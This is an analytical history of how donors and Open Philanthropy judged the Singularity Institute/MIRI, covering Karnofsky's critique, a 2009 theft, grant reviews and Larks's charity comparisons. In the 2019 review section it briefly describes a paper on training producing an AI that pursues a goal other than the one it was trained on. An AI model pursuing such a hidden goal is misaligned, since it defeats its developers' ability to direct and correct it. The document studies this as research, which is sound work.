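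Karnofsky also complained that the staff spent little time on Friendly AI or the theory behind it. The core staff seemed more occupied with LessWrong posts and rationality training. They published few papers for a group of their size, and under the strategic plan, Yudkowsky was to write books for a popular audience.

Muehlhauser explained that a Friendly AI team would need at least a few million dollars a year and a supply of exceptional mathematicians who cared about the problem. The Institute had neither, so it had first tried to build a movement that could provide both. Karnofsky had anticipated such an answer, arguing that if the Institute's main activity was to spread its own way of thinking, it was even more important to test whether that thinking was any good. Muehlhauser's explanation meant that anyone who gave before 2012 to fund research had mostly paid for recruitment.

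### The theft and the accounts

In 2009 two people who worked for the Institute stole $118,803 from it, equal to more than a fifth of its $541,080 budget that year. Karnofsky regarded this as a major failure of hiring, financial controls or both. He had also seen no satisfactory public statement from the Institute about what happened and where the case stood.

Brandon Reinhart, a prospective donor, had come across the same theft a year earlier and reached a much more favourable conclusion. For *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), he went through the Institute's tax filings for 2002 to 2009 and copied the figures into a spreadsheet. He had no connection with the Institute and had never given to it, though he had just pledged enough to send one person to its rationality camp.

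Reinhart found that the Institute had taken in more than it spent in every year except 2008. Its officers' pay had fallen for several years while its programmes grew, and the Summit made money in 2010. He also found errors. The 2006 filing opened with $70,179 less than the previous year's figures implied, but the later filings were consistent, and he concluded that no money was missing. He noted that the Institute was going to court to recover the stolen money. He judged its finances sound, although it had less than a year's spending in reserve, and decided to donate more than he had pledged.

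Reinhart had assumed that the Institute relied on small gifts from many people, and was surprised to find that just three donors had given a total of $323,000 in 2007. He recommended that the Institute broaden its base of supporters, build larger savings, account for its spending in more detail and share more news of what its researchers were doing.

Reinhart and Karnofsky disagreed less than their conclusions suggest. Tax filings can show whether a charity spends within its means, but not whether its research is any good. Reinhart acknowledged this, and his suggested next steps included asking GiveWell for advice and finding some way to verify the value of the Institute's core research. Karnofsky was more demanding about the theft, because he asked how the Institute had let it happen.

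Muehlhauser supplied some of the missing information in July 2012. Earlier that year the Institute had won court judgments requiring both former employees to repay everything they took, and it had recovered several thousand dollars so far. It had merged its bank accounts so there were fewer to watch. At least three staff members now checked them regularly, as did a treasurer who was on neither the staff nor the board.

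Under Muehlhauser's reply, a reader reported showing Karnofsky's post to a friend studying accounting. The friend asked whether an outside accountant audited the Institute's statements, learned that none did, and said he would never give to such an organisation. Muehlhauser answered that the Institute was hiring a bookkeeper to get its records into a state an auditor could approve, which would cost money. He said that finding an accounting firm to do the audit for free was around number 27 on his list of urgent tasks. He offered to reserve gifts for an audit if donors asked.

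The discussion also included a defence of the Institute's honesty. According to someone who took part in the board's deliberations, the board expected donors to punish the Institute for reporting the theft. It reported the theft anyway, partly because it felt a duty to donors and partly because embezzlers often move from one nonprofit to another until somebody prosecutes them. Muehlhauser knew of another charity that had lost more and told nobody. Donors who compare charities by their reported thefts will therefore tend to favour those that don't report them.

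### How the Institute had been run

In the comments under Karnofsky's post, Muehlhauser listed recent improvements at the Institute, and Yudkowsky added that they could not have happened without more money than it had received in earlier years. Muehlhauser disagreed in public with his own senior researcher. Many of the changes had cost very little, he said, and others had cost less than things the Institute had already paid for, such as apartments in Berkeley for visiting fellows. (In early 2011, according to the interview notes that GiveWell (2011) published, the fellows programme cost about $15,000 a month.)

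Muehlhauser had no management experience when he took over. He said he read what experts advised, asked people who had solved the same problem, and did what they said. In his view, the Institute had tried every method "except the method of trying". When he phoned its official advisers, most of them told him that nobody from the Institute had ever asked them for advice.

Yudkowsky then clarified that he had known he could not run the organisation and had hoped others would while he did research and wrote the Sequences, but they did not succeed either. He said donations had kept the Institute going until it found Muehlhauser, and had let it risk paying him before anyone knew he would become executive director.

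Another reader, who had worked with several small charities, thought the Institute had been quite normal, having often seen such charities take years to turn from a group of enthusiasts into a professional organisation. Someone who knew the visiting fellows programme from the inside recalled that its internal scoring system gave no points for improving the organisation. A third reader asked, if the Institute had ignored standard advice about running a nonprofit, how confident anyone could be that it wasn't also ignoring standard knowledge when it disagreed with mainstream AI researchers.

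A commenter under Karnofsky's post noticed that the Institute's income had risen several years before its management improved. In the meantime, the extra money had attracted thieves as well as talented people. The commenter asked whether the Institute lacked resources or competence. Muehlhauser's evidence suggested that it lacked competence, since he had fixed a good deal with little money. But Yudkowsky had identified a real risk of refusing to fund a badly run charity: it may close before it finds somebody who can run it well.

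### Karnofsky's advice to donors

Some supporters told Karnofsky that the Institute deserved money even if its arguments were weak and its staff unimpressive, because the stakes were so high. He rejected this as Pascal's mugging, as he had in 2010. Muehlhauser quoted an estimate by Bostrom under which human extinction would be as bad as the loss of more than 10 million billion lives. On that figure, a gift with a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction would save 10,000 lives on average. A gift to a group a thousand times less likely to succeed would still save ten, so donors would hardly need to ask how good the group was, and Karnofsky's assessment would be pointless.

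The Institute still did not defend the argument, and Muehlhauser said its position was that its chance of making a large difference was not tiny. Both sides agreed on this, so the quality of the organisation mattered a great deal, because it would need capable people to have more than a tiny chance.

Karnofsky considered the reduction of global catastrophic risks, including threats of human extinction, a promising area for philanthropy, and GiveWell Labs planned to investigate it. But he did not think donors should support an organisation merely because it was the only one working on the cause they cared about. He advised anyone determined to give in this area to use a donor-advised fund and state that the money would later go to groups that reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster). One person could set up such a fund for several donors and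 put "existential risk" in its name.

Karnofsky argued that withholding money in this way would probably do more for the Institute's mission than giving it to the Institute, through the effect on incentives alone. If a hundred supporters each put $500 into a fund of this kind, the Institute would see $50,000, nearly a tenth of its 2009 budget, that it might win by improving. Anyone planning a rival group would see the same money. Karnofsky did not want to take this to the extreme. He thought the case for giving the Institute some funding was stronger than the case for giving it as much as it had.

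He hoped for one or more of three results. New arguments might change his mind, and he would then probably try to raise money for the Institute himself. The Institute might accept his criticisms and become more effective over a few years. Or it might fail to change and lose supporters, whose money would go to other ways of doing good. He expected any of these results to serve the Institute's mission, regardless of the effect on the Institute itself.

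Muehlhauser agreed that the mission mattered more than the organisation. If a new group was better at reducing AI risk and just as flexible, he wrote, the Institute should probably close and try to move its donors and best people there. But he thought reform would be easier than a fresh start, because the Institute already had supporters and had learned, at some expense, how to run a charity whose subject sounds like science fiction. He admitted that it also had a bad reputation, which a new group would not have.

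He objected that the institution holding the money in a donor-advised fund need not follow the donor's wishes. Karnofsky doubted that large providers such as Vanguard, Schwab or Fidelity would overrule a recommendation to give to the Institute, and said anyone could easily test this. Muehlhauser looked into it and agreed.

Muehlhauser's better objection was that improving an organisation costs money and doesn't excite donors. For example, some people would not donate without an audit, but the Institute needed donations to pay for the bookkeeping an audit required. Withholding money can make a charity want to change but leave it unable to afford to. Karnofsky's advice to withhold donations also probably created less incentive than usual, because Muehlhauser already accepted most of the criticism of the Institute's management and had started to act on it.

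A reader with experience of Wikimedia, the charity behind Wikipedia, raised a related point in the LessWrong discussion *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*. Wikimedia sought small gifts partly because they reduced large donors' influence over it. If the Institute's small donors left and Thiel stayed, Thiel would provide a larger share of its income, and the Institute would have less reason to care what the small donors thought.

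In the same discussion, one reader claimed everybody should already have known that giving to the Institute was a bad idea. Another, who read LessWrong mainly for the cognitive science and philosophy, replied that people there had often said the opposite, and that Karnofsky had greatly changed their own mind.

### Which charities to compare it with

Karnofsky thought the deepest disagreement was about what the Institute had to show. As he understood them, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky thought it only had to show that AI risk was overwhelmingly important and that the Institute compared well with other groups working on it. Karnofsky wanted it to compare well with every organisation that asks for donations.

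In his reply, Muehlhauser had argued that people who care about future generations should put reducing existential risk first, and that AI was the most important of these risks. This was partly because a Friendly AI could prevent all the others, whereas solving the dangers of biotechnology would not reduce the danger from AI. In his view, that left two organisations, the Institute and FHI, and he thought each did things the other could not. FHI had academic credibility, while the Institute could pursue research that universities considered weird and reach people in unusual ways, such as through Yudkowsky's novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*.

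Karnofsky rejected the first step because he did not believe the size of the possible loss should dominate every other consideration. The second step did not persuade him either. It showed how much good solving the problem of AI would do, but a donor also needs to know how likely a gift is to help solve it.

One reader told Muehlhauser that it was an extraordinary claim to say that an organisation was exceptionally good at turning money into a lower risk of extinction, and that he had not provided extraordinary evidence. Yudkowsky objected that large consequences don't make a claim improbable. His example was global warming, which has very large consequences, yet ordinary physics predicts that carbon dioxide will trap heat. He was right, but the reader's claim concerned the Institute's ability, and few organisations are exceptionally able. Yudkowsky added that the key question was which group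 reduced existential risk most efficiently, and that he would leave it to others to debate how the Institute compared with a charity for puppies with rare diseases.

Yudkowsky's comparison seems natural for a donor who has already decided to spend money on the risk from AI. But Karnofsky advised withholding donations, and a donor who can wait should also compare the Institute with groups that don't exist yet. Karnofsky also held that a broader mission needs a more impressive team, so by his rule the Institute's reply had raised the standard it had to meet. He had enjoyed the Sequences, the novel and the Summit, which Muehlhauser offered as the Institute's main achievements, but did not think they were enough.

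Wei Dai, the commenter whom Karnofsky had quoted on cryptography, then asked him what impressive things an organisation would need to have done before donors could trust it with a mission as broad as reducing the risk from AI by any means. Dai also asked how likely such an organisation was to come into existence within five or ten years if a large share of the Institute's donors put their money into donor-advised funds. Muehlhauser said he would like to know too.

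Karnofsky's advice depends on a number he had not given, a weakness the question exposed. If a future group would do ten times as much good with each dollar as the Institute would do now, waiting is expected to do more good when the chance of that group appearing is above one in ten. Waiting can be better at lower odds too, because a donor can still give to the Institute later if no such group appears, though by then the work may have lost years it needed.

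The two sides had not settled the matter by January 2014, when Karnofsky spoke with Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky for Open Philanthropy's *Conversation on existential risk* (2014). He told them the right thing to be interested in was global catastrophic risks, which also include disasters that humanity would survive.

### Which reforms can be documented

Several reforms that address Karnofsky's complaints predate his post. The Institute released its strategic plan in August 2011 as part of a wider effort to be more transparent, according to MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011). That autumn Vassar left to help found a medical company and Muehlhauser took over. By then the staff of seven were keeping logs of their work, according to *A brief summary of recent happenings*, a post on LessWrong. MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report,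 December 2011* (2012) includes the plan to move rationality training into a separate organisation. Muehlhauser dated the court judgments over the theft to early 2012.

Karnofsky's post can't have caused any of these changes. His earlier criticism might have, since he had complained about the lack of endorsements and outside tests in the February 2011 interview, six months before the strategic plan. But the Institute was also hiring new people, including Muehlhauser and the development director, Louie Helm, who both arrived in September 2011. They might have made the same changes without his criticism.

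The largest changes, the sale of the Summit and the turn to technical research, came after the post. In the newsletter Helm published about the sale, Muehlhauser called it the biggest shift in the Institute's operations since 2006. The new focus on research addressed the complaint that staff spent their time on other things.

In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Muehlhauser explained the new focus by saying that nobody else would make the technical progress, and that technical work attracted more capable people and more interest from universities. Other groups had meanwhile taken over the community-building and rationality training. None of these reasons depends on Karnofsky's criticism, although the sale and the new focus fit it well. Although MIRI had become more transparent, Karnofsky, one of its closest observers, began the meeting by saying that he often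 talked with Amodei and the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt about how bad its strategy looked, but that he didn't really know what it was doing or why.

The audit eventually happened. MIRI's *Financial Statements* for 2025 include a report from independent auditors, dated July 2026, who found that the accounts fairly presented its finances in all material respects. The same auditors had also approved the 2024 accounts. Donors can now rely on MIRI's figures more than Reinhart could when he worked from tax filings. But Karnofsky had worried about the controls that should have prevented the theft, and the auditors gave no opinion on how well MIRI's controls work, as is usual in such reports.

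MIRI may have adopted audits simply because it grew. In 2012 Yudkowsky said that audits usually start at $2 million a year in donations, which the Institute had not reached. MIRI's income from all sources, including investments, exceeded that amount in both 2024 and 2025.

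## Open Philanthropy's 2016 review and the donors who published their own reasons

On 6 September 2016, MIRI (2016) announced its largest grant to date, $500,000 from Open Philanthropy, whose executive director was Karnofsky. The same day, Karnofsky (2016) explained in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* how he had gone from doubting the case for work on AI risk to advocating it. But he and his colleagues were still unconvinced by MIRI's research, and they published their reasons along with the grant.

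### What Karnofsky took back

In 2012 Karnofsky had been struck by how few experts endorsed the Singularity Institute. In a longer account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), he recalled assuming that a subject this important must have experts, and that they kept quiet because they knew of strong counterarguments. His best guess at those counterarguments was tool AI. In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and got to know people who worked in machine learning. He gathered that most of their colleagues had no particular reason for dismissing the danger and were either uninterested or afraid of looking unserious.

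Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* changed Karnofsky's mind further. He had skimmed it before publication, thought its message very close to MIRI's, and expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead, it attracted much favourable attention. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that there was a "value alignment problem", that of giving an AI goals that match human values. Karnofsky saw no researcher respond to the book with the distinction he had drawn between tools and agents. By early 2015 he had decided that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about these risks than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff.

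He also became less hopeful about tool AI. He now thought reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, might make agents easier to build than tools. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks, produces programs that are very hard to inspect. He no longer suspected that MIRI's staff relied on anything like Pascal's mugging, since they usually argued that the important scenarios had a probability of at least 1% or 10%. He thought MIRI was better run and more focused than in 2012.

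But Karnofsky kept much of his earlier outlook. He still thought people do better when they can try something, see what happens and adjust, and that effective altruists gave this too little weight. He also would not act on an argument merely because nobody had found a flaw in it. For people with very little time to investigate, he thought it "highly defensible" to support GiveWell's top charities over more speculative work. Many small donors are in that position, and his change of mind did not imply that they should give to MIRI.

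### What the reviewers read

MIRI's research did not fit neatly into any academic field, so Open Philanthropy had trouble finding people who could judge it. Beckstead, who had debated Pascal's mugging with Karnofsky in 2010, now worked there and led the investigation. MIRI sent five of its best results from the previous 18 months. At Open Philanthropy's request, it favoured work by newer researchers, which would better indicate what another new hire might contribute.

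The four technical advisors were Amodei, Steinhardt, Paul Christiano and Christopher Olah. Two of them examined each of the four written papers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student provided outside reviews. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result, so it presented it in person to Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI risk. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how MIRI's research might make AI safer. Finally, the advisors met with Beckstead, Dewey and Karnofsky for a day.

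The advisors already had opinions about MIRI. Christiano had collaborated with its researchers, which was another reason to favour recent work. Amodei and Steinhardt were the two advisors Karnofsky had talked to about his doubts over MIRI's strategy.

Four of the five results concerned "logical uncertainty". An outside reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) illustrated the idea with a very distant digit of pi. Ordinary probability theory treats the digit as already settled, so the probability that it is a 7 is either zero or one. For someone without time to calculate the digit, one in ten is a more sensible answer. MIRI wanted a theory of how to assign such probabilities.

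The remaining paper, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was about programs that reason about themselves. Suppose a program installs a new version of itself only after proving that version sound, and each new version must do the same for its successor. Gödel's theorems show that a powerful logical system can't prove its own consistency, so the program can't simply accept every proof its successor might make. Fallenstein and Kumar used a stack of assumptions, each slightly stronger than the one below. A program that starts with ten levels can approve a successor with nine, which can approve one with eight, and so on. They built software that carries out the logical part but had not yet tried it on a real self-updating program.

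The outside reviewer of that paper guessed that only about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. The two advisors agreed that the paper was good work but disagreed about how useful it was. One rated its promise "fairly typical" of AI safety research. The other called it the most impressive MIRI paper they knew of but "less promising than usual", because they expected future AI to rely on rules of thumb and use proofs only occasionally.

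The other papers mostly impressed the reviewers less. One was about predicting the results of computations that take longer and longer to finish, and an outside reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive its main results in a day or two. Another reviewer estimated that an expert would need a couple of weeks, and found gaps in the proof. An advisor objected to a different paper because it guaranteed only that a program's probabilities would eventually become reasonable, so the program could still be certain of something false when it had to act.

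### The graduate student and MIRI's reply

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress on its main research agenda, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks from AI compared with other research Open Philanthropy might support. It was less sure of the second conclusion because some advisors thought a version of the research could be valuable. But they agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

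Open Philanthropy reported in its 2016 review that the advisors thought MIRI's reviewed work was about what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and that a supervised student would have done substantially more. The comparison covered only that work, but it was easy to remember and became the best-known line in the assessment.

Nate Soares, Muehlhauser's successor as MIRI's executive director, accepted many of the criticisms. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) said that two of the papers were not very compelling on their own. One gave a way to respect logical relations, so that the probabilities of mutually exclusive statements never add up to more than one. The other gave a way to learn from patterns, such as how often each digit appears in pi. The simplest versions of the two methods conflicted,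 and the attempt to combine them had led to the fifth result, "logical induction", which none of the outside reviewers had seen.

Before the reviews came in, Beckstead asked Soares to predict them. Soares thought "meh" was the most likely outside verdict on three of the four papers, and gave the one on long computations only an 8% chance of a "good". The reviews were generally unenthusiastic, as he predicted, but the Fallenstein and Kumar paper received the best outside review after he had given it only a 10% chance of a "good". He also said he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws, and one reported several. MIRI then posted clarifications of the proof.

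Yudkowsky had given a reason to expect poor reviews. He thought the ideas that eventually made AI safe would be simple at heart, and that reviewers who hadn't spent years on the problem would find them obvious. If he was right, poor reviews are only weak evidence against MIRI. But a group doing worthless research would get the same reviews and could give the same explanation, so his argument doesn't help a donor judge whether MIRI's research is worthwhile. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that MIRI had predicted the reaction, but saw no compelling alternative to its existing methods.

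In the comments on MIRI's autumn 2016 appeal on the EA Forum, Soares blamed himself for some of the trouble. He had tried to answer Dewey's questions about which specific disaster each piece of research would prevent, although MIRI mostly didn't choose its research that way. Midway through the process, Dewey wrote down what he thought he had learned, and Soares found many misunderstandings, so Dewey's 100 hours were worth less than they sound. But a commenter called Gregory argued that if MIRI could not explain itself to Dewey, who had worked with it before, it had little hope of persuading the wider field.

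### Why the grant was $500,000

Open Philanthropy could have given MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers, but decided against it because of doubts about the research. It thought any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year was defensible, and picked the amount that best signalled its attitude.

Open Philanthropy decided to give MIRI something partly because its own assessment might be wrong. Christiano, who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic of its advisors. Open Philanthropy also thought that MIRI might draw more people into AI safety and, being unusually pessimistic, might notice problems that others missed. Another reason was that some MIRI staff had begun a second line of research closer to ordinary machine learning, though Open Philanthropy wasn't confident that MIRI would be good at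 it.

Other reasons for supporting MIRI concerned what it had already done. It had written in depth about value alignment as early as 2001, and the advisors and decision-makers generally agreed that it deserved some support for that. Its senior staff had also given a lot of time to the review, and Open Philanthropy expected to ask for more of their time.

However, Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem, or reluctant to work on it in case people associated them with MIRI.

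Some of the reasons for this decision do not apply to small donors. Someone with $500 to give doesn't owe MIRI for taking part in a review, and has little need to signal an attitude to other funders. The argument that MIRI's research might be better than it looked applies to a gift of any size, as does the question of whether MIRI needed the money. MIRI was fairly comfortable financially, spending about $2 million a year with $2.4 million to $2.6 million in reserve. Soares said he would stop spending extra time on fundraising only if MIRI could run on $3 million to $4 million a year with two years of reserves.

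### The larger grant in 2017

Open Philanthropy had said it was unlikely to keep renewing its support after two or three years without a stronger case for the research. Before that time had passed, it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year (Open Philanthropy, 2017). MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) called the grant by far the largest contribution MIRI had received.

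The main reason was one very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy said the reviewer was a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and generally regarded in the field as outstanding. Nobody comparable had been so excited by MIRI's work before. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical, given the balance of its advisors' opinions, but it now saw a much more solid case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It had also made more grants in the area by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

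Donors could read most of the 2016 reviews, but not the review that mattered most in 2017. An EA Forum reader asked Open Philanthropy how it had evaluated the larger grant, and learned that Open Philanthropy did not have permission to share the reviewer's identity or reasoning. The reader objected that a single anonymous opinion was a poor basis for a grant of this size. Open Philanthropy had partly answered this in its announcement, where it said that it would not generally have given another lab so much on this basis alone, and that it was adding the review to a case it had made publicly the year before. Dewey did publish his own view of MIRI's main research in 2017, though he didn't consider it definitive.

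Gregory had bet Carl Shulman, another participant in effective altruism, $1,000 at even odds on whether Open Philanthropy's next assessment of the research would be more favourable. Gregory lost, and Shulman chose MIRI to receive the money.

Open Philanthropy now aimed to provide about half of MIRI's budget, which left other donors to provide the rest. It usually avoids giving more than half, partly so that the organisations it supports stay independent. Because the grant was a fixed sum for three years, small donors had little reason to worry that their gifts would lead Open Philanthropy to give less in that period.

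### A donor answers the review

In late 2016, Owen Cotton-Barratt decided to give to MIRI for the first time and explained why on the EA Forum. He worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism and had talked with MIRI's researchers over about three years. He partly agreed with Open Philanthropy and did not fully endorse MIRI's work. He wasn't convinced that MIRI's agenda, or any other, was what AI safety needed, so he wanted people to pursue several.

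Cotton-Barratt thought the comparison with a graduate student was unfair. Stating a problem precisely can be most of the work, and the solution may then be easy, so a reviewer who looks mainly at the difficulty of the proofs will miss much of what the researchers did. Supervised students also make quick progress largely because others have already laid the foundations of their field. He knew mathematics doctoral students at Oxford and found it plausible that the most talented of them could match the reviewed work, but the wording of the comparison suggested a much lower standard to him.

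Steinhardt, one of the reviewers, replied that the reviewers had cared about the theory as well as the proofs. He quoted an outside reviewer who had asked why the properties MIRI studied were the right ones, and who saw no obvious way to repair the definitions. Cotton-Barratt conceded that he "hadn't quite done my homework", but he still saw a difference in attitude. If MIRI couldn't clearly explain the value of its work, Open Philanthropy suspected there might not be much, while he tended to give MIRI the benefit of the doubt. He had some evidence for doing so, since MIRI's researchers had once failed to persuade him that decision theory mattered for AI safety, then succeeded more than a year later.

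Few of his reasons for giving concerned changes at MIRI itself. Two or three years earlier, he had thought it more urgent to build a field of AI safety within mainstream AI research, which MIRI was badly suited to do. By 2016 other groups were doing this, and they lacked capable people more than money. MIRI had people it could hire and had just missed its fundraising target, so an extra $1,000 was likely to produce more work there than at a group that already had money it couldn't spend well. He guessed that this made MIRI 5 to 20 times more attractive, relative to other technical work, to someone deciding where to donate than to someone deciding where to work. He was very unsure of the figure, but concluded that MIRI "may well be the best marginal use of money today".

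Cotton-Barratt also considered withholding his gift to make MIRI rethink its priorities, much as Karnofsky had advised in 2012. He decided against it because MIRI was already moving in a direction he liked and because withholding seemed rather uncooperative. He preferred to give the money and tell the staff his concerns. This was reasonable because he knew several of them and could expect them to listen. A stranger who gave $100 and raised concerns would have less influence, though withholding $100 wouldn't achieve much either.

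Muehlhauser, MIRI's former executive director, commented that he had donated too, for very similar reasons, and that he shared Cotton-Barratt's reaction to the review. By then he worked at Open Philanthropy, but he had played no part in its decision on the grant. His agreement shows that Open Philanthropy's staff could dissent in public, but it is weaker as independent support for MIRI because he used to run it.

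### Judging a field without foundations

Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member who had worked there from 2008 to 2012, questioned how much anyone should expect outsiders to understand. She described research as starting with a vague idea in one person's head, which becomes an intuition that a few colleagues share. Later, many people in the field find it interesting but disagree about its value, and finally everyone recognises its worth. She followed the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who argued that a young field can go a long time without any work reaching that last stage, and she thought AI safety was such a field.

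On this view, disagreement among Open Philanthropy's advisors was normal. Salamon concluded that researchers in a young field should have secure funding so that they can follow their own judgement without worrying about what funders will find useful. She accepted that most of them might then produce less, but thought that the best results would improve and that these mattered most.

Cotton-Barratt agreed with much of this but defended the effort to be clear, because people who try to explain an idea often discover that they don't understand it as well as they thought. Salamon favoured explaining research one is already doing, but was more doubtful about choosing research because it will be easy to explain. Cotton-Barratt accepted the distinction and suspected that MIRI did too little to explain the research it was already doing. Another commenter had promised to write up an idea from a MIRI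 workshop. They could describe it at a party but got completely lost when they tried to write it down, and thought that an awful lot of what MIRI knew was folklore of this kind.

Salamon's argument is a good reason not to dismiss MIRI just because experts disagreed about it. But it would apply equally to a weak research group in the same field, so a donor who accepts it still needs another way to choose between groups, such as the private conversations Cotton-Barratt relied on.

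### The four "endorsements"

When MIRI began its appeal in September 2016, Soares wrote that the grant was not a full endorsement, linked to the review's criticisms and discussed some of them. When Gregory called the review hardly a ringing endorsement, Soares agreed that it was quite critical and not an endorsement.

On 22 December, after falling short of its target, MIRI added an update. It now referred readers to "external endorsements of MIRI as a good place to give this winter" and named Dewey, Beckstead, Cotton-Barratt and Ben Hoskin, but did not quote any of them.

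Dewey and Beckstead had suggested where individuals might donate that year, and MIRI was one of ten "reasonably strong options in causes of interest". This was a limited recommendation that did not rank MIRI above the other nine. They had also helped decide that MIRI's research did not justify a larger grant. A reader who saw only their names under the word "endorsements" would probably have assumed they supported MIRI more strongly.

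The word suits Cotton-Barratt better, since he gave his own money and thought MIRI might be the best place for it. MIRI named Hoskin with no more explanation than the others, so donors had to read his evaluation to learn how strongly he favoured MIRI. In MIRI's defence, it had claimed only that the four considered it a good place to give, and a donor could believe that while seriously doubting its research. Cotton-Barratt had such doubts, and listed several ways his donation might be a mistake.

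## How Larks's annual reviews compared AI safety charities

In December 2016, in the first of his annual reviews, Larks complained that donors could learn a good deal about MIRI from that year's assessments but little about where else to give. Open Philanthropy had not compared a gift to MIRI with a gift to any other group. Cotton-Barratt had chosen MIRI, but he was a research fellow at FHI, and Larks thought it would have been inappropriate for Cotton-Barratt to donate to his own employer. Readers therefore could not infer from his choice that MIRI was better than FHI.

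Larks published a review every year until 2021. He compared the job to GiveWell's research on global health charities and to a securities analyst's research on companies for investors. But he couldn't measure anything comparable to lives saved or profits, so he warned at the start that he would have to rely heavily on judgement.

### From a year of papers to a donation

Larks began each review by collecting the papers on AI risk published from the previous December through November, since he published his reviews in December. He sorted the papers by organisation because most donors give to organisations. When several organisations had worked on a paper, he gave most of the credit to the first author's organisation. For example, MIRI got only part of the credit for a 2016 paper on agents that reason about each other, because the first author came from an Australian university.

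Larks then read the papers and judged how much each one added. He also asked whether researchers who weren't worried about AI safety would have written it anyway, which can change how papers rank. Suppose one paper is worth ten points but has a 90% chance of appearing without the charity, while another is worth three points and has only a 10% chance. On average, the charity adds one point by producing the first paper and 2.7 by producing the second. Larks never gave papers points, but he reasoned in this way, which favoured MIRI because hardly anyone else was doing its kind of mathematics.

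Larks then compared each organisation's output with its budget, which worked best when two organisations did similar work. In 2018 he compared the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge with the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small, geographically dispersed group. Both studied many kinds of disaster and mostly wrote about strategy. CSER had a budget of around $1 million, while GCRI spent about $140,000. Larks wasn't sure that GCRI had produced less, so he donated to GCRI. The difference in budgets was so large that a reader could disagree with him about several of the papers and still reach the same conclusion.

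From 2018 he also compared each organisation's reserves with its budget for the coming year, to see how urgently it needed money.

Larks's work in finance shaped much of his approach. He thought new charities, like start-ups, should get their money from people who know them well, and that other donors should wait for a track record they can check. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Stuart Russell founded at the University of California, Berkeley, opened in 2016 with more than $5 million. Larks wished it luck but did not donate. Two years later, it had produced many papers he could read, and he donated.

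### MIRI's figures in the 2019 review

The 2019 review contains enough figures to follow the method through for MIRI and to compare it with CHAI and GCRI.

| | MIRI | CHAI | GCRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spent in 2019 | $6.0 million | $2.0 million | $250,000 |
| Planned for 2020 | $6.8 million | $2.15 million | $250,000 |
| Cash and pledges | $9.35 million | $4.65 million | $310,000 |
| Years of reserves | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
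| Works reviewed under its own heading | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Works he called excellent | 1 | 2 | 0 |

MIRI had $9.35 million and planned to spend $6.8 million, which gave it about 1.4 years of reserves. Larks called this a "very naïve calculation". He doubted that charities needed much more than 18 months of reserves, and MIRI had about 16 or 17, so by his standard it had a reasonable claim to more money.

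Larks thought one of MIRI's two papers was excellent. That paper, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, explained how training could produce an AI that pursues a different goal from the one it was trained on. The other, by Vanessa Kosoy, described an algorithm that learns to avoid irreversible mistakes with occasional human help. Larks found the proof hard to follow and was unsure how strong the algorithm's guarantee would be in practice.

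Spending per work covered in Larks's review means very little as a comparison, and he did not calculate it. It comes to $3 million for MIRI, about $330,000 for CHAI and $83,000 for GCRI. MIRI had announced in 2018 that it would keep most new results private, so its two papers were a small part of what its staff had done. Larks also covered only the most relevant of CHAI's many publications.

Reserves played little part in Larks's final donation decisions. He gave to CHAI and not to MIRI, although CHAI had more years of reserves. He acknowledged that this made CHAI's need less urgent, but he was impressed by its research and saw few other ways to fund technical work. He decided against MIRI because it disclosed too little and already had a large budget. He also gave to GCRI, whose output had fallen, in case the fall was only a matter of timing.

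In both 2017 and 2018, Larks wrote that he had once again failed to "reduce charity selection to a science". Instead, he subjectively weighed the organisations' productivity against their resources. His judgement takes much longer to check than his arithmetic, because a reader has to read the same papers.

### Six editions

In 2016 Larks considered only published articles and compared them with each organisation's spending. In 2017 he said he would wait to judge MIRI's online research notes until they became papers. By 2018 he was reviewing blog posts alongside papers. An organisation could therefore look more productive in a later edition partly because he was counting more of its work.

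Larks also changed how he calculated reserves. In 2018 he subtracted any funding already committed for the coming year from a charity's budget, then divided its cash and grants by the remainder. From 2019 he divided by the whole budget. A charity with $6 million in cash and grants, a $4 million budget and $1 million of committed funding would have had two years of reserves by the first method and 18 months by the second. In 2018 he thought a year of reserves gave a charity plenty of time to raise more, but in 2019 he allowed about 18 months.

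He kept the limit low because money in the bank does no good until somebody spends it, and because a charity with large reserves has less need to convince donors of its value. In 2018 he added that if donors consistently want charities to hold less than the charities want, a cautious charity will cut its work to make its money last. Donors will then conclude that it needs even less, and eventually the money will go to groups that turn it into research sooner. He didn't repeat this argument in 2019, and it doesn't account for how larger reserves help a charity hire.

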